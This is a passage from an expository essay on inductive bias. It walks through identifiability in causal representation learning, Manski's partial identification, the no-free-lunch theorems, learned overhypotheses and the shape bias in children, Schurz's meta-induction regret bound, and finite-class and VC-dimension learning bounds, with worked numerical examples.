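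*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) uses a similar condition for hidden factors that cause one another. In its model, the measurements are linear mixtures of the factors, and each environment is an intervention on several factors at once, but the learner does not know which ones. For every pair of factors, one environment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The random variation must also change by a different ratio for each factor between two settings. Under these conditions, the data identify the factors, the causal graph and the targets of the interventions, apart from the factors' labels and scale.

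Changing several factors at once greatly reduces the number of environments needed. Changing one factor at a time takes about as many environments as there are factors. With four environments, we can change each of six factors in a different pair of them, which satisfies the condition on pairs. By the same method, ten environments are enough for 252 factors.

Identifiability does not ensure a good estimate from a realistic amount of data, so Lee and colleagues also prove bounds on the error in finite samples. They cite an earlier guarantee for single-factor interventions in which the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

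In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow almost any smooth, invertible mixing function. Their interventions can be "soft", meaning they change how a factor responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, as many genetic interventions do. They prove that the full causal graph is identifiable if each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise and the environments differ in enough ways. Their conditions require at least eight environments even for two factors joined by an arrow. The factors themselves may remain partly mixed, because an estimated factor can also depend on any cause of the true factor that directly affects all of the true factor's effects.

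Another approach uses an auxiliary variable, something the learner observes alongside the data, such as the time or a label. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) describes earlier proofs that factors can be identifiable if they are independent given this variable, and uses cell perturbations as the additional information. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) proves identifiability when the auxiliary variable is itself one of the factors, but only under an assumption about the mixing function that the paper acknowledges is strict. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists other sources of information, including changes over time and paired observations from before and after an intervention.

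Most of these results assume that the mixing function stays the same across environments. In the school example, both schools' tests must measure abilities in the same way. If the second school used a different verbal test, its scores could vary more because of the test rather than the students. The additional data identify the factors only when combined with an assumption about what has not changed, and that assumption needs its own support.

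### Bounds instead of a single answer

A learner can also report every answer that remains possible, like the cautious learner in the shop who would say only that the number of apples was even. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value.

Suppose a survey asks a random sample of people for a number between 0 and 1. The answers have a mean of 0.6, but 20% of people do not reply. If all the missing answers were 0, the full mean would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. If they were all 1, it would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The full mean must lie between 0.48 and 0.68. A larger survey with the same response rate would estimate these limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together, because the gap between them equals the share of missing answers.

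Many researchers would assume that the missing answers resemble the observed ones, which gives a single estimate of 0.6. The weaker assumption that the missing answers have a mean between 0.4 and 0.8 gives a range from 0.56 to 0.64. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that econometricians therefore recommend trying several sets of assumptions to see how much each adds to the conclusion.

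The same method applies to causes, because we never see how a child who does not play violent games would have behaved after playing them. In the earlier table, 40% of children play and are aggressive. If everyone played, the aggressive share would be at least 0.4, and it could be as high as 0.9 if the half who don't play all became aggressive. If nobody played, the share would be between 0.1 and 0.6. Games could therefore raise the share by as much as 0.8 or lower it by as much as 0.2. With two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1, this range always has a width of one and includes zero, so observation without further assumptions can never show that the games have any average effect.

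The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case analysis in 1954, later decided that its bounds were too wide to be useful. But a modest assumption can narrow such bounds a great deal. In Manski's example, data from three doctors' patients put the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. If the ranges did not overlap, no common value would be possible, and the assumption would be false.

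### Deciding without choosing a theory

Manski explicitly connects partial identification to underdetermination. The set of values that remain possible corresponds to the set of theories that the evidence and credible assumptions do not rule out. Econometricians also take it for granted that data support conclusions only in combination with assumptions, which is close to Duhem's point that hypotheses are tested in groups. People often go on to accept one of the remaining theories, for example because it is the simplest. Manski objects to this because a person who has to act can take all of them into account.

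Suppose treatment A cures exactly 50% of patients, while treatment B cures somewhere between 40% and 90%. The maximin rule chooses the treatment with the best worst case, which is A. The minimax-regret rule chooses the treatment whose largest possible shortfall from the better option is smallest. Choosing A could mean up to 40 fewer cures per hundred patients than choosing B, whereas choosing B could mean at most 10 fewer than choosing A, so this rule chooses B.

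If the planner can divide the patients between treatments, the minimax-regret division is 80% on B and 20% on A. If B turns out to cure 90%, putting 20% of patients on A loses 0.2 × 40, or 8 cures per hundred patients. If B cures only 40%, putting 80% on B loses 0.8 × 10, which is also 8. No other division has a smaller worst-case loss.

The data do not determine whether the planner should use maximin, minimax regret, or a Bayesian calculation that assigns a prior to B's cure rate. Manski accepts that a decision made this way is at best reasonable rather than optimal. The planner does not have to believe one theory, but still needs a rule for acting on several. The planner also needs a complete list of the possibilities, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not deal with the unconceived alternatives that worry Stanford.

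## Can anything be learned without an inductive bias?

Manski's planner can act without settling on one theory, but assumptions have already narrowed the possibilities the planner considers. A more ambitious learner would assume nothing and predict from the observations alone. In a small example, we can count every possibility and calculate how accurate its predictions would be.

### Counting the functions that fit

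Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that the function returns 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and must predict its output for 0.

Sixteen inputs remain, and each could have any of 19 outputs. So 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the data. To count the ones that return 7 for 0, we fix that output and let the other 15 vary, which gives 19¹⁵ functions, or about 15 quintillion. The count is the same for every other possible output. Whatever the learner predicts for 0, it will be right for exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit.

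The same argument works for any finite problem. If there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each output. The learner's method makes no difference, because all these functions produce the same data and the learner therefore makes the same prediction for all of them.

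Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x, which returns 0 for 0. But this function fits too:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19

"Modulo 19" means that we add or subtract multiples of 19 until the result is between 0 and 18. As with the earlier rival curves, the added term is zero at the three observed inputs. At the input 0, it is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which becomes 9 when we add 19 × 19 = 361.

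| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| f₂(x) | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Earlier there were infinitely many rival curves, but here we can calculate exactly what share of the possibilities agrees with each prediction. The small size of f₁'s hypothesis class, the 361 straight lines, is not a reason to prefer f₁, because f₂ belongs to an equally small class of 361 cubics.

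### A uniform prior learns nothing

A Bayesian might try to avoid bias by giving all 19¹⁹ functions the same prior probability. The three observations eliminate most of them and leave the rest equally probable, so each possible output for 0 has a probability of 1/19, as before. Even after the outputs for 18 of the 19 inputs have been observed, all 19 possible outputs for the last input are still equally probable.

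Trial and error does no better. Suppose a learner picks a function at random from those that fit the three observations, tests it on five more inputs, and picks another if it fails. About one function in 2.5 million will pass. A function that passes gives the correct output for eight inputs, but its outputs for the other 11 are still random.

A very slight bias changes the result. Suppose the learner gives f₁ a prior probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over all the functions. Only one function in 6,859 (19³) fits the three observations, so the 99% shrinks to about 0.014%, while f₁ keeps its 1%. After rescaling, f₁ has a probability of 98.6%. But a learner that started with 1% on f₂ would be just as confident, from the same data, that the answer is 9. With 1% on each, both functions would end up just below 50%, because they fit the observations equally well.

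### Wolpert's theorems

In the 1990s the American researcher David Wolpert proved a family of results that became known as the "no free lunch" theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) scores algorithms only on cases outside their training data, so they get no credit for memorizing that data. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error under as many possible true rules as B does.

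Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, an algorithm predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. Two simple algorithms both guess T on the first day. After that, "repeat" predicts yesterday's outcome and "switch" predicts the opposite.

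| What happens | Mistakes by "repeat" | Mistakes by "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. The same is true of all 128 possible algorithms, because for any algorithm and any set of days, there is exactly one history in which the algorithm is right on those days and wrong on the others. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm is therefore wrong half the time on average.

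The theorems also apply to methods for choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back part. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines one scientist who does this and another who keeps the algorithm that predicts worst. The second scientist's method also turns data into predictions, so it wins as often as the first over all possible rules. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct rules for which the second method wins, and that no scientist would want to use it. But nobody has written down the assumption about the world that would justify preferring cross-validation.

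Perverse methods can succeed even on simple patterns. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) gives an example in which one method predicts whichever of 0 and 1 has been more common so far, choosing 1 if they are tied. This method is always wrong on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so a method that always predicts the opposite is always right. A person would soon notice the alternation, but would then be extrapolating that pattern instead of how common each digit has been.

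### Is the average over all functions a fair test?

The main objection is that the theorems average over all possible functions, nearly all of which have no pattern. Averaging over them uniformly amounts to assuming that each unseen output is drawn at random, independently of anything observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that critics pointed this out in 1995 and concluded that the uniform distribution describes a universe in which learning is impossible. All algorithms therefore do equally well under that distribution.

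Whether a uniform prior allows learning depends on which possibilities it treats as equally probable. Suppose the oatmeal has been tasty three days in a row. If all sequences of days are equally probable, the chance that it will be tasty tomorrow is still 1/2. If instead all long-run frequencies of tasty oatmeal are equally probable, and the order of the days doesn't matter, the chance is 4/5. This follows from a rule due to the French mathematician Laplace, which gives the chance as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k tasty days out of n.

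Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems do not assume a uniform world. The uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, and saying that the real world is not uniform does not show which algorithm to use. The oatmeal table illustrates this. If the only possible histories are TTT and NNN, equally likely, then "repeat" is wrong a sixth of the time and "switch" five sixths of the time. If they are instead TNT and NTN, the figures reverse. Neither world is uniform, so to choose between the two rules we have to know how the world departs from uniformity.

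Wolpert also proves the theorem for an average over priors. If algorithm A does better than B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same problem arises for priors, because nothing justifies weighting them all evenly either. They also doubt that it is meaningful to say that the universe assigns objective probabilities to learning problems. These are good reasons to reject the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent, but they do not affect Wolpert's more modest point that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another needs an assumption that favours it.

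Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose such an assumption and offer evidence for it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. There are few short programs, so almost no random data can be produced by one. For a random string of bits of any length, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can output it is at most about one in 500,000.

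Real data are very different. If a neural network predicts the labels in a data set well, we can store the network and a list of corrections instead of the labels. This greatly reduced the space needed for the labels in most of the tables and image collections the team tried. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into pictures, with one pixel for each column, and used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with one another. Even before training, language models with random settings produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

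Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the theorems are "completely misaligned with the real world" and that debates about inductive bias should leave the theorems out. Their results are good evidence that many practical problems share enough structure for one flexible learner to handle them all, so the theorems are a poor argument for designing a new algorithm for every problem. But a learner that prefers compressible patterns still has an inductive bias, and the evidence that this bias works comes from data that people chose to collect, often because they expected to find something predictable. Wolpert never denied that some algorithms work better than others in practice, since his 1996 theorems concern what we can prove without assumptions about the world.

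### What the theorem still shows

Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker result that doesn't rely on an average. For any "data-only" algorithm, meaning one whose conclusions depend only on the data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another data-only algorithm does well.

The 19-value example shows why. Once an algorithm has predicted values for the 16 unseen inputs, we can choose a function that fits the three observations but differs from every prediction. Another algorithm, which ignores the data and always returns the function we chose, is right every time. Success was therefore possible, and the first algorithm failed because of its own bias.

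Some algorithms can be better than others even if none is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable methods for predicting endless sequences. For every such method, there is another that does well in all the same cases and some others, so no method does well in every case.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that computer scientists can still prove some algorithms better than others because many standard algorithms are not data-only. The user also has to supply a hypothesis class, such as the set of straight lines. Learning theory can then explain why an algorithm that returns the line with the fewest errors on the data is a more sensible choice than one that returns the line with the most. This explanation is relative to the class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a class may serve well in some situations,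 but no class has an absolute justification that covers them all.

The user must therefore get the hypothesis class from somewhere, and past experience is the obvious place to look.

### Bags of marbles

Goodman, who invented "grue", also described how experience can teach a bias. Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that each contains marbles of a single colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag. If they then draw one blue marble from a new bag, they will expect the rest of that bag to be blue. None of the earlier bags contained blue marbles, but they support the claim that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this claim an overhypothesis, a general claim about which more specific hypotheses are likely to be true.

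We can reproduce this reasoning with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which has a prior over overhypotheses as well as over the contents of each bag. Suppose all marbles are black or white, and consider two overhypotheses:

- **Uniform:** each bag contains a single colour, and the two colours are equally likely.
- **Mixed:** each marble is black or white with equal probability, regardless of the others in its bag.

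The learner initially assigns a probability of only 1% to the overhypothesis that bags are uniform. It draws four marbles from a bag and all four are black. The probability of this is 1/2 if bags are uniform and 1/16 if they are mixed, so the odds in favour of uniform bags increase eightfold. Each further bag that yields four matching marbles increases the odds eightfold again.

| Bags sampled so far | Probability that bags are uniform | Chance that the second marble from a new bag matches the first |
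|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

After four bags, the learner needs only one marble from the next bag to predict the rest of that bag confidently. It has acquired a strong bias about new bags from only 16 marbles. The psychologists Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a fuller model in 2007 that also allows every degree of uniformity between these two extremes.

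The mixed overhypothesis is the same as a uniform prior over every possible colouring of the marbles. A learner completely certain of it could draw a million matching marbles and still give even odds that the next one would match, so learning was possible only because the learner initially gave a 1% probability to the alternative.

### Gavagai and the shape bias

Children learning to talk face a problem that Quine described in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but also "animal", "white" or "running". Stranger meanings fit too, such as "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at the rabbit does not exclude these, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its undetached parts.

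Young children nevertheless learn many words from a few examples. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object and gave it a made-up name. The children usually extended the name to objects with the same shape, even when the size or texture was very different. When the experimenters used no name and asked only which objects went together, the preference for shape was weaker. Psychologists call this preference in learning names the shape bias.

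Children might learn the shape bias the way Goodman's reasoner learned about the bags, with each name as a bag and the objects it applies to as the marbles. Smith and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2002. They invented four categories of object and taught the names to 17-month-olds, who do not yet reliably generalize by shape. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in features such as colour and material. After seven weekly sessions, the experimenters introduced new objects with new names. The trained children extended these names by shape, but untrained children did not. The trained children also learned names for objects faster outside the laboratory.

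The groups were small, but the comparison is good evidence that experience with a few categories can teach a bias about categories in general. Kathryn Dewar and Fei Xu found a similar ability in nine-month-olds. The infants watched an experimenter take objects from several boxes, each holding objects of one shape. They then looked longer when the experimenter took two different shapes from a new box than when the two shapes matched, which suggests that the difference surprised them.

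Children also learn exceptions. Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman told three-year-olds stories in which an unfamiliar object was either a creature or a tool. Children who heard about a creature paid attention to texture as well as shape when deciding which other objects shared its name. Some psychologists therefore think children treat shape as a clue to what kind of thing an object is, rather than simply naming objects by shape.

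The shape bias solves only part of Quine's problem. It favours "rabbit" over "white" or "running", but it can't distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts", because both apply whenever the same shapes are present. The children in the 2002 experiment also had to treat objects as wholes and notice shape before they could learn that shape mattered for names, so they started with some bias.

### Learning a bias is also learning

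Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting theorem to a sequence of complete problems and prove that not every bias can come from earlier experience in this way.

Return to functions on 19 values, and suppose a learner will meet N of them in turn. Suppose too that it eventually finds out every output of each function it has met. The proof has three steps:

1. Give each of the 19¹⁹ possible functions its own number.
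2. The whole sequence of problems is now a single function. Its input is a position in the sequence, and its output is the number of the function at that position.
3. Apply the counting theorem to this larger function. After m problems, (19¹⁹)ᴺ⁻ᵐ sequences fit what the learner has seen, and equal numbers of them continue with each of the 19¹⁹ functions.

Even if the solution to each of the first hundred problems is a straight line, the next solution could be any function, and most sequences that begin this way do not continue with a straight line. A learner with a uniform prior over sequences would therefore learn nothing about the next problem from the first hundred.

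The learner in the marble example avoided this result because its prior over overhypotheses was not uniform in this sense. Suppose it had also given 1% to a rival overhypothesis, on which the first three bags are uniform and all later ones are mixed. After three bags, the rival fits the data as well as the claim that all bags are uniform, and the chance that two marbles from the fourth bag will match is 73% instead of 92%. The fourth bag could refute this rival, but not another on which the change comes after the fourth bag. We could add another level, with a prior over kinds of overhypothesis, but the same problem would arise there.

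In a toy model of natural selection by Ebtekar and colleagues, selection prepares a population for new inputs only if the population started with a bias. Each creature computes some fixed function on the 19 values. Each day brings a new input, and only creatures that return that same number survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures would survive the fourth day, so three days of selection would not have improved their chances. But if 1% of the original creatures computed f₁ and the rest were spread evenly over all the functions, nearly 99% of the remaining creatures would survive the fourth day.

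The arithmetic is the same as for the Bayesian learner who gives f₁ a prior probability of 1%, because selection changes a population in the same way that Bayes' rule changes a prior. Real populations were never uniform, since physics and chemistry make some simple mechanisms much more common than others. This may explain how living things came to learn well, but it does not show that their biases will keep working, and the same is true of Quine's innate sense of similarity.

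*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) describes evolution, culture and science as a chain of learners, each starting from the beliefs the previous one reached. The first learner has nothing to inherit and must begin with an arbitrary guess. On this view, a modern learning program succeeds partly because of what its designers already knew, and they knew it partly because of what earlier people knew. Tracing the explanation further back never leads to a stage without a bias.

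### Schurz's reply to Hume

If experience alone cannot justify a bias, perhaps we can justify a way of choosing among biases without predicting what the world is like. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed this idea into a reply to Hume.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had tried something similar in the 1930s. He compared induction to a fisherman's net. The fisherman does not know whether there are fish in the sea, but taking the net cannot hurt, and without it he will catch nothing. But Reichenbach could not show that induction does at least as well as every other method. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* explains that for any method, we can construct a sequence of events on which it fails and a different method succeeds. A clairvoyant, if one existed, might also predict coin tosses that no scientist could.

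Schurz therefore compares methods only with "accessible" ones, whose predictions and past record the learner can see, even if the learner doesn't understand how they work. If an accessible clairvoyant predicted better than scientists, the learner would come to rely on the clairvoyant. Schurz calls this strategy meta-induction, because it applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events.

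Simply copying whichever method has done best so far would be a mistake. In one of Schurz's simulations, four deceptive methods each go wrong exactly when the learner copies them. The learner's success rate falls towards zero, although the four methods are right three quarters of the time on average. Using a weighted mixture of their predictions avoids this failure.

Suppose there are K methods and T rounds of prediction, and each prediction has a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). If method i has a total loss of Lᵢ so far, its weight is exp(−ηLᵢ), where η is a positive number that controls how quickly bad methods lose weight. For example, if η is 0.5 and two methods have total losses of 2 and 5, their weights are 0.82 and 0.18 when rescaled to sum to 1. If they then give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the mixture predicts 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

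The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning known as prediction with expert advice. Let L be the mixture's total loss after T rounds and L* the total loss of the best method in the pool. The loss must be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. The proof follows the sum of all the weights:

1. The sum starts at K, because every weight starts at 1. It ends no lower than exp(−ηL*), because that is the weight of the best method alone.
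2. In a round where the mixture has loss ℓ, the sum is multiplied by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). This follows from convexity and a standard inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding.
3. Over all T rounds, exp(−ηL*) ≤ K exp(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / T). Dividing by T then gives:

(L − L*)/T ≤ √(ln K / 2T)

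The left-hand side is the average regret, the amount per round by which the mixture does worse than the best method. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, it is at most about 0.034, so if the best method has an average loss of 0.20, the mixture's average loss is at most about 0.234. This version requires the learner to know the number of rounds in advance. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, removes this requirement by varying η over the rounds, but this roughly doubles the bound, to 0.068.

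The proof makes no assumption about the events, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them. Schurz answers Hume in two steps. The first is a mathematical argument that it is reasonable to follow the mixture, whatever the world is like. The second is the observation that inductive methods, such as those of science, have so far predicted better than accessible alternatives such as clairvoyance or guessing. The mixture therefore gives most weight to inductive methods, and we are justified in relying on them. The argument is not circular in the way Hume described, because the first step does not use induction.

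### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound compares the mixture with the best method in the pool, but it does not guarantee that this method predicts well. Suppose the events are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the loss is the distance between the prediction and the result, and ten methods guess independently. Every method has an expected loss of 0.5 per round, and so does the mixture, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. But by luck, the best of the ten will typically finish with an average loss of about 0.476. The mixture's regret is then about 0.024, which is within the bound. Schurz's theorem is therefore consistent with Wolpert's, because the mixture can have a small regret even when it predicts no better than chance.

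Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. On the usual Bayesian account of decisions, we judge a method by its expected loss under a prior, and a guarantee about regret does not favour one method over another by that standard. Wolpert also accuses Schurz of relying on a prior that treats all frequencies as equally probable, like the one behind Laplace's rule. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz replies that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. Schurz is right about this, because the proof of the regret bound does not use a prior. It remains open whether someone who wants true predictions should be satisfied with low regret.

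The bound also concerns past rounds. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that at best it justifies following scientific methods for now, because their lead could disappear. Schurz accepts that the justification depends on the evidence so far, but says the same is true of every scientific theory. A harder objection is that the original argument covers only the next event. Schurz extends it to predictions about more distant events, but concedes that laws meant to hold forever need a justification beyond predictive success.

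The argument also needs a way to separate methods that have made the same predictions so far. If one method expects emeralds to be green and another expects them to be grue, their records are identical until the critical date, and the mixture gives them equal weight if both were in the pool from the start. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* sets aside the problem of choosing a language and avoids this difficulty with an inductive bias, the assumption that methods use only ordinary properties such as green.

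The choice of the pool is also an inductive bias. The bound grows slowly with the number of methods, and a million methods over 1,000 rounds give a regret of at most 0.083 per round. But if we try to avoid choosing by including a method for every possible sequence of T zeros and ones, the pool has 2ᵀ methods and the bound is √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, however many rounds there are. One method is then certain to be perfect, but at every round, among the methods with any given number of correct predictions so far, half predict 0 and half predict 1. The mixture therefore always predicts 1/2 and has an average loss of 0.5.

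## How does an inductive bias make learning possible?

A learner that excludes most hypotheses from the start can do much better than one that considers them all. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from random samples, lets us calculate how much this restriction bias helps.

Suppose a program has to learn which emails are spam. It records 20 yes-or-no features of each email, such as whether it contains a link or comes from a known sender, so it can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) kinds of email. The program assumes that the true rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. For example, an email might be spam exactly when it contains a link and does not come from a known sender. A conjunction can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. Without this restriction, there would be 2 to the power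 of 1,048,576 possible rules, which has more than 300,000 digits.

A program can easily find a conjunction that fits the examples. It takes all 20 features of the first spam email as its conditions, then deletes any condition that a later spam email fails to meet, a method similar to one in Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*. But we also want to know how often the resulting rule will be wrong about new emails.

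### The finite-class bound

Let H be the hypothesis class, |H| the number of models in it, and m the number of examples. Call a model bad if it is wrong about more than a share ε of new emails, and let δ be the risk of failure we are willing to accept. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the bound in essentially three steps:

1. A bad model is right about a random email with probability less than 1 − ε. It is therefore right about m independent emails with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm).
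2. There are at most |H| bad models. The chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| exp(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H that fits all m examples has an error of at most:

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m

Suppose we want an error of at most 0.1 and accept a 5% risk of failure. For conjunctions, ln(3²⁰) is about 21.97 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.1 is about 249.7, so 250 emails are enough.

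The bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the extra examples needed to search the class. This logarithm grows slowly. Going from 20 features to 40 multiplies the number of conjunctions by 3.5 billion but raises the number of examples needed only from 250 to 470.

If the program allows every possible rule, ln|H| is about 727,000 and the bound is 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of possible emails. Fewer examples might be enough, but the counting argument shows that the program cannot do much better than memorize. Averaged over all the rules that fit the examples, it is wrong on half of the emails it has not seen. If all emails are equally common, it needs about 1.7 million random examples to bring its average error down to 10%, and by then it has seen 80% of the possible emails.

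### What the guarantee assumes

We have to sum over all the bad models because the program chooses its model after seeing the data. If one coin lands heads 30 times in a row, we should suspect that it is biased. But if we toss 3.5 billion fair coins 30 times each, about three of them will land heads every time by luck. Likewise, a good fit is weaker evidence for a model when the program has searched a large class to find it. For the same reason, we have to fix the class before looking at the examples.

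The proof also assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, so the theorem does not answer Hume. It doesn't answer Goodman either, because emeralds examined before 2050 are not a random sample of all emeralds if the date of examination matters.

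The last assumption is that the true rule belongs to H, and we can drop it if we accept a weaker conclusion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every model in H on new cases differs from its error on the examples by at most:

√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/2m)

Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence, because it covers all the models at once. For the 20-feature conjunctions, keeping the difference within 0.1 takes about 1,300 examples. The best conjunction may still be a poor rule, but if so, its errors on the examples will probably show it.

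### Capacity

Many useful classes are infinite, so the size of the class cannot be what matters in general. Suppose the program uses a single number, the length of the email, and assumes that emails are spam if they are shorter than some cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but the program can go wrong only between the longest spam email and the shortest genuine one in its sample. A direct proof shows that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 37 for the same error and risk as before. A computer that stores the cut-off in 64 bits has at most 2⁶⁴ cut-offs to choose from, and the finite-class bound requires 474 examples. The number is this high because the bound counts two cut-offs as different models even when they classify every email in the sample the same way.

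In the early 1970s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure of a class's capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class "shatters", meaning that its models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on those points. The VC dimension is the standard measure of capacity for yes-or-no questions.

| Models that answer "yes" for points | VC dimension | A pattern they cannot produce with one more point |
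|---|---|---|
| below a cut-off | 1 | no for the lower point, yes for the higher |
| inside an interval | 2 | yes, no, yes |
| inside an upright rectangle | 4 | yes for the leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom points, no for a fifth |
| where a polynomial of degree at most k is positive | k + 1 | yes and no alternating |
| where a polynomial of any degree is positive | infinite | none |

Once a sample is larger than the VC dimension, the number of patterns the class can produce grows much more slowly than the number of possible patterns. Intervals can produce 56 of the 1,024 patterns on 10 points, and 5,051 of about 10³⁰ on 100 points. The class therefore behaves like a finite one, and a proof similar to the one above works. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε.

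If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples guarantees success in every case. However large m is, the class shatters some set of 2m points, meaning that it contains a model for every way of labelling them. In the words of *Understanding Machine Learning*, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." A learner that sees the labels of only m of these points has no information about the other labels. So for any learner, there is a rule in the class and a distribution of cases for which it has at least a one in seven chance of being wrong about an eighth or more of new cases.

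The number of adjustable parameters in a class of models does not determine its capacity. For example, the models that output "yes" wherever sin(θx) is positive have only one parameter, θ. But a large θ makes the curve oscillate so quickly that the class can shatter sets of any size, which means its VC dimension is infinite.

### Overfitting, underfitting and structural risk minimization

A learner overfits when it does well on its training data but much worse on new cases. It underfits when its class contains no good model, so it does badly even on the training data. *Understanding Machine Learning* divides a learner's error into two corresponding parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse model because the sample is unrepresentative. Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error but tends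 to increase the estimation error.

Vapnik developed structural risk minimization to balance the two. The user lists several classes in advance, and the learner picks the model that minimizes its error on the examples plus a penalty for the capacity of its class. The penalty is the uniform convergence bound, with δ divided by the number of classes so that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

Suppose the spam program has 2,000 examples and considers four classes, with δ = 0.05. The sample errors below are invented, and the penalties follow from the formula.

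| Class | Lowest error on the examples | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single condition | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| One conjunction | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Either of two conjunctions | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Any rule | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

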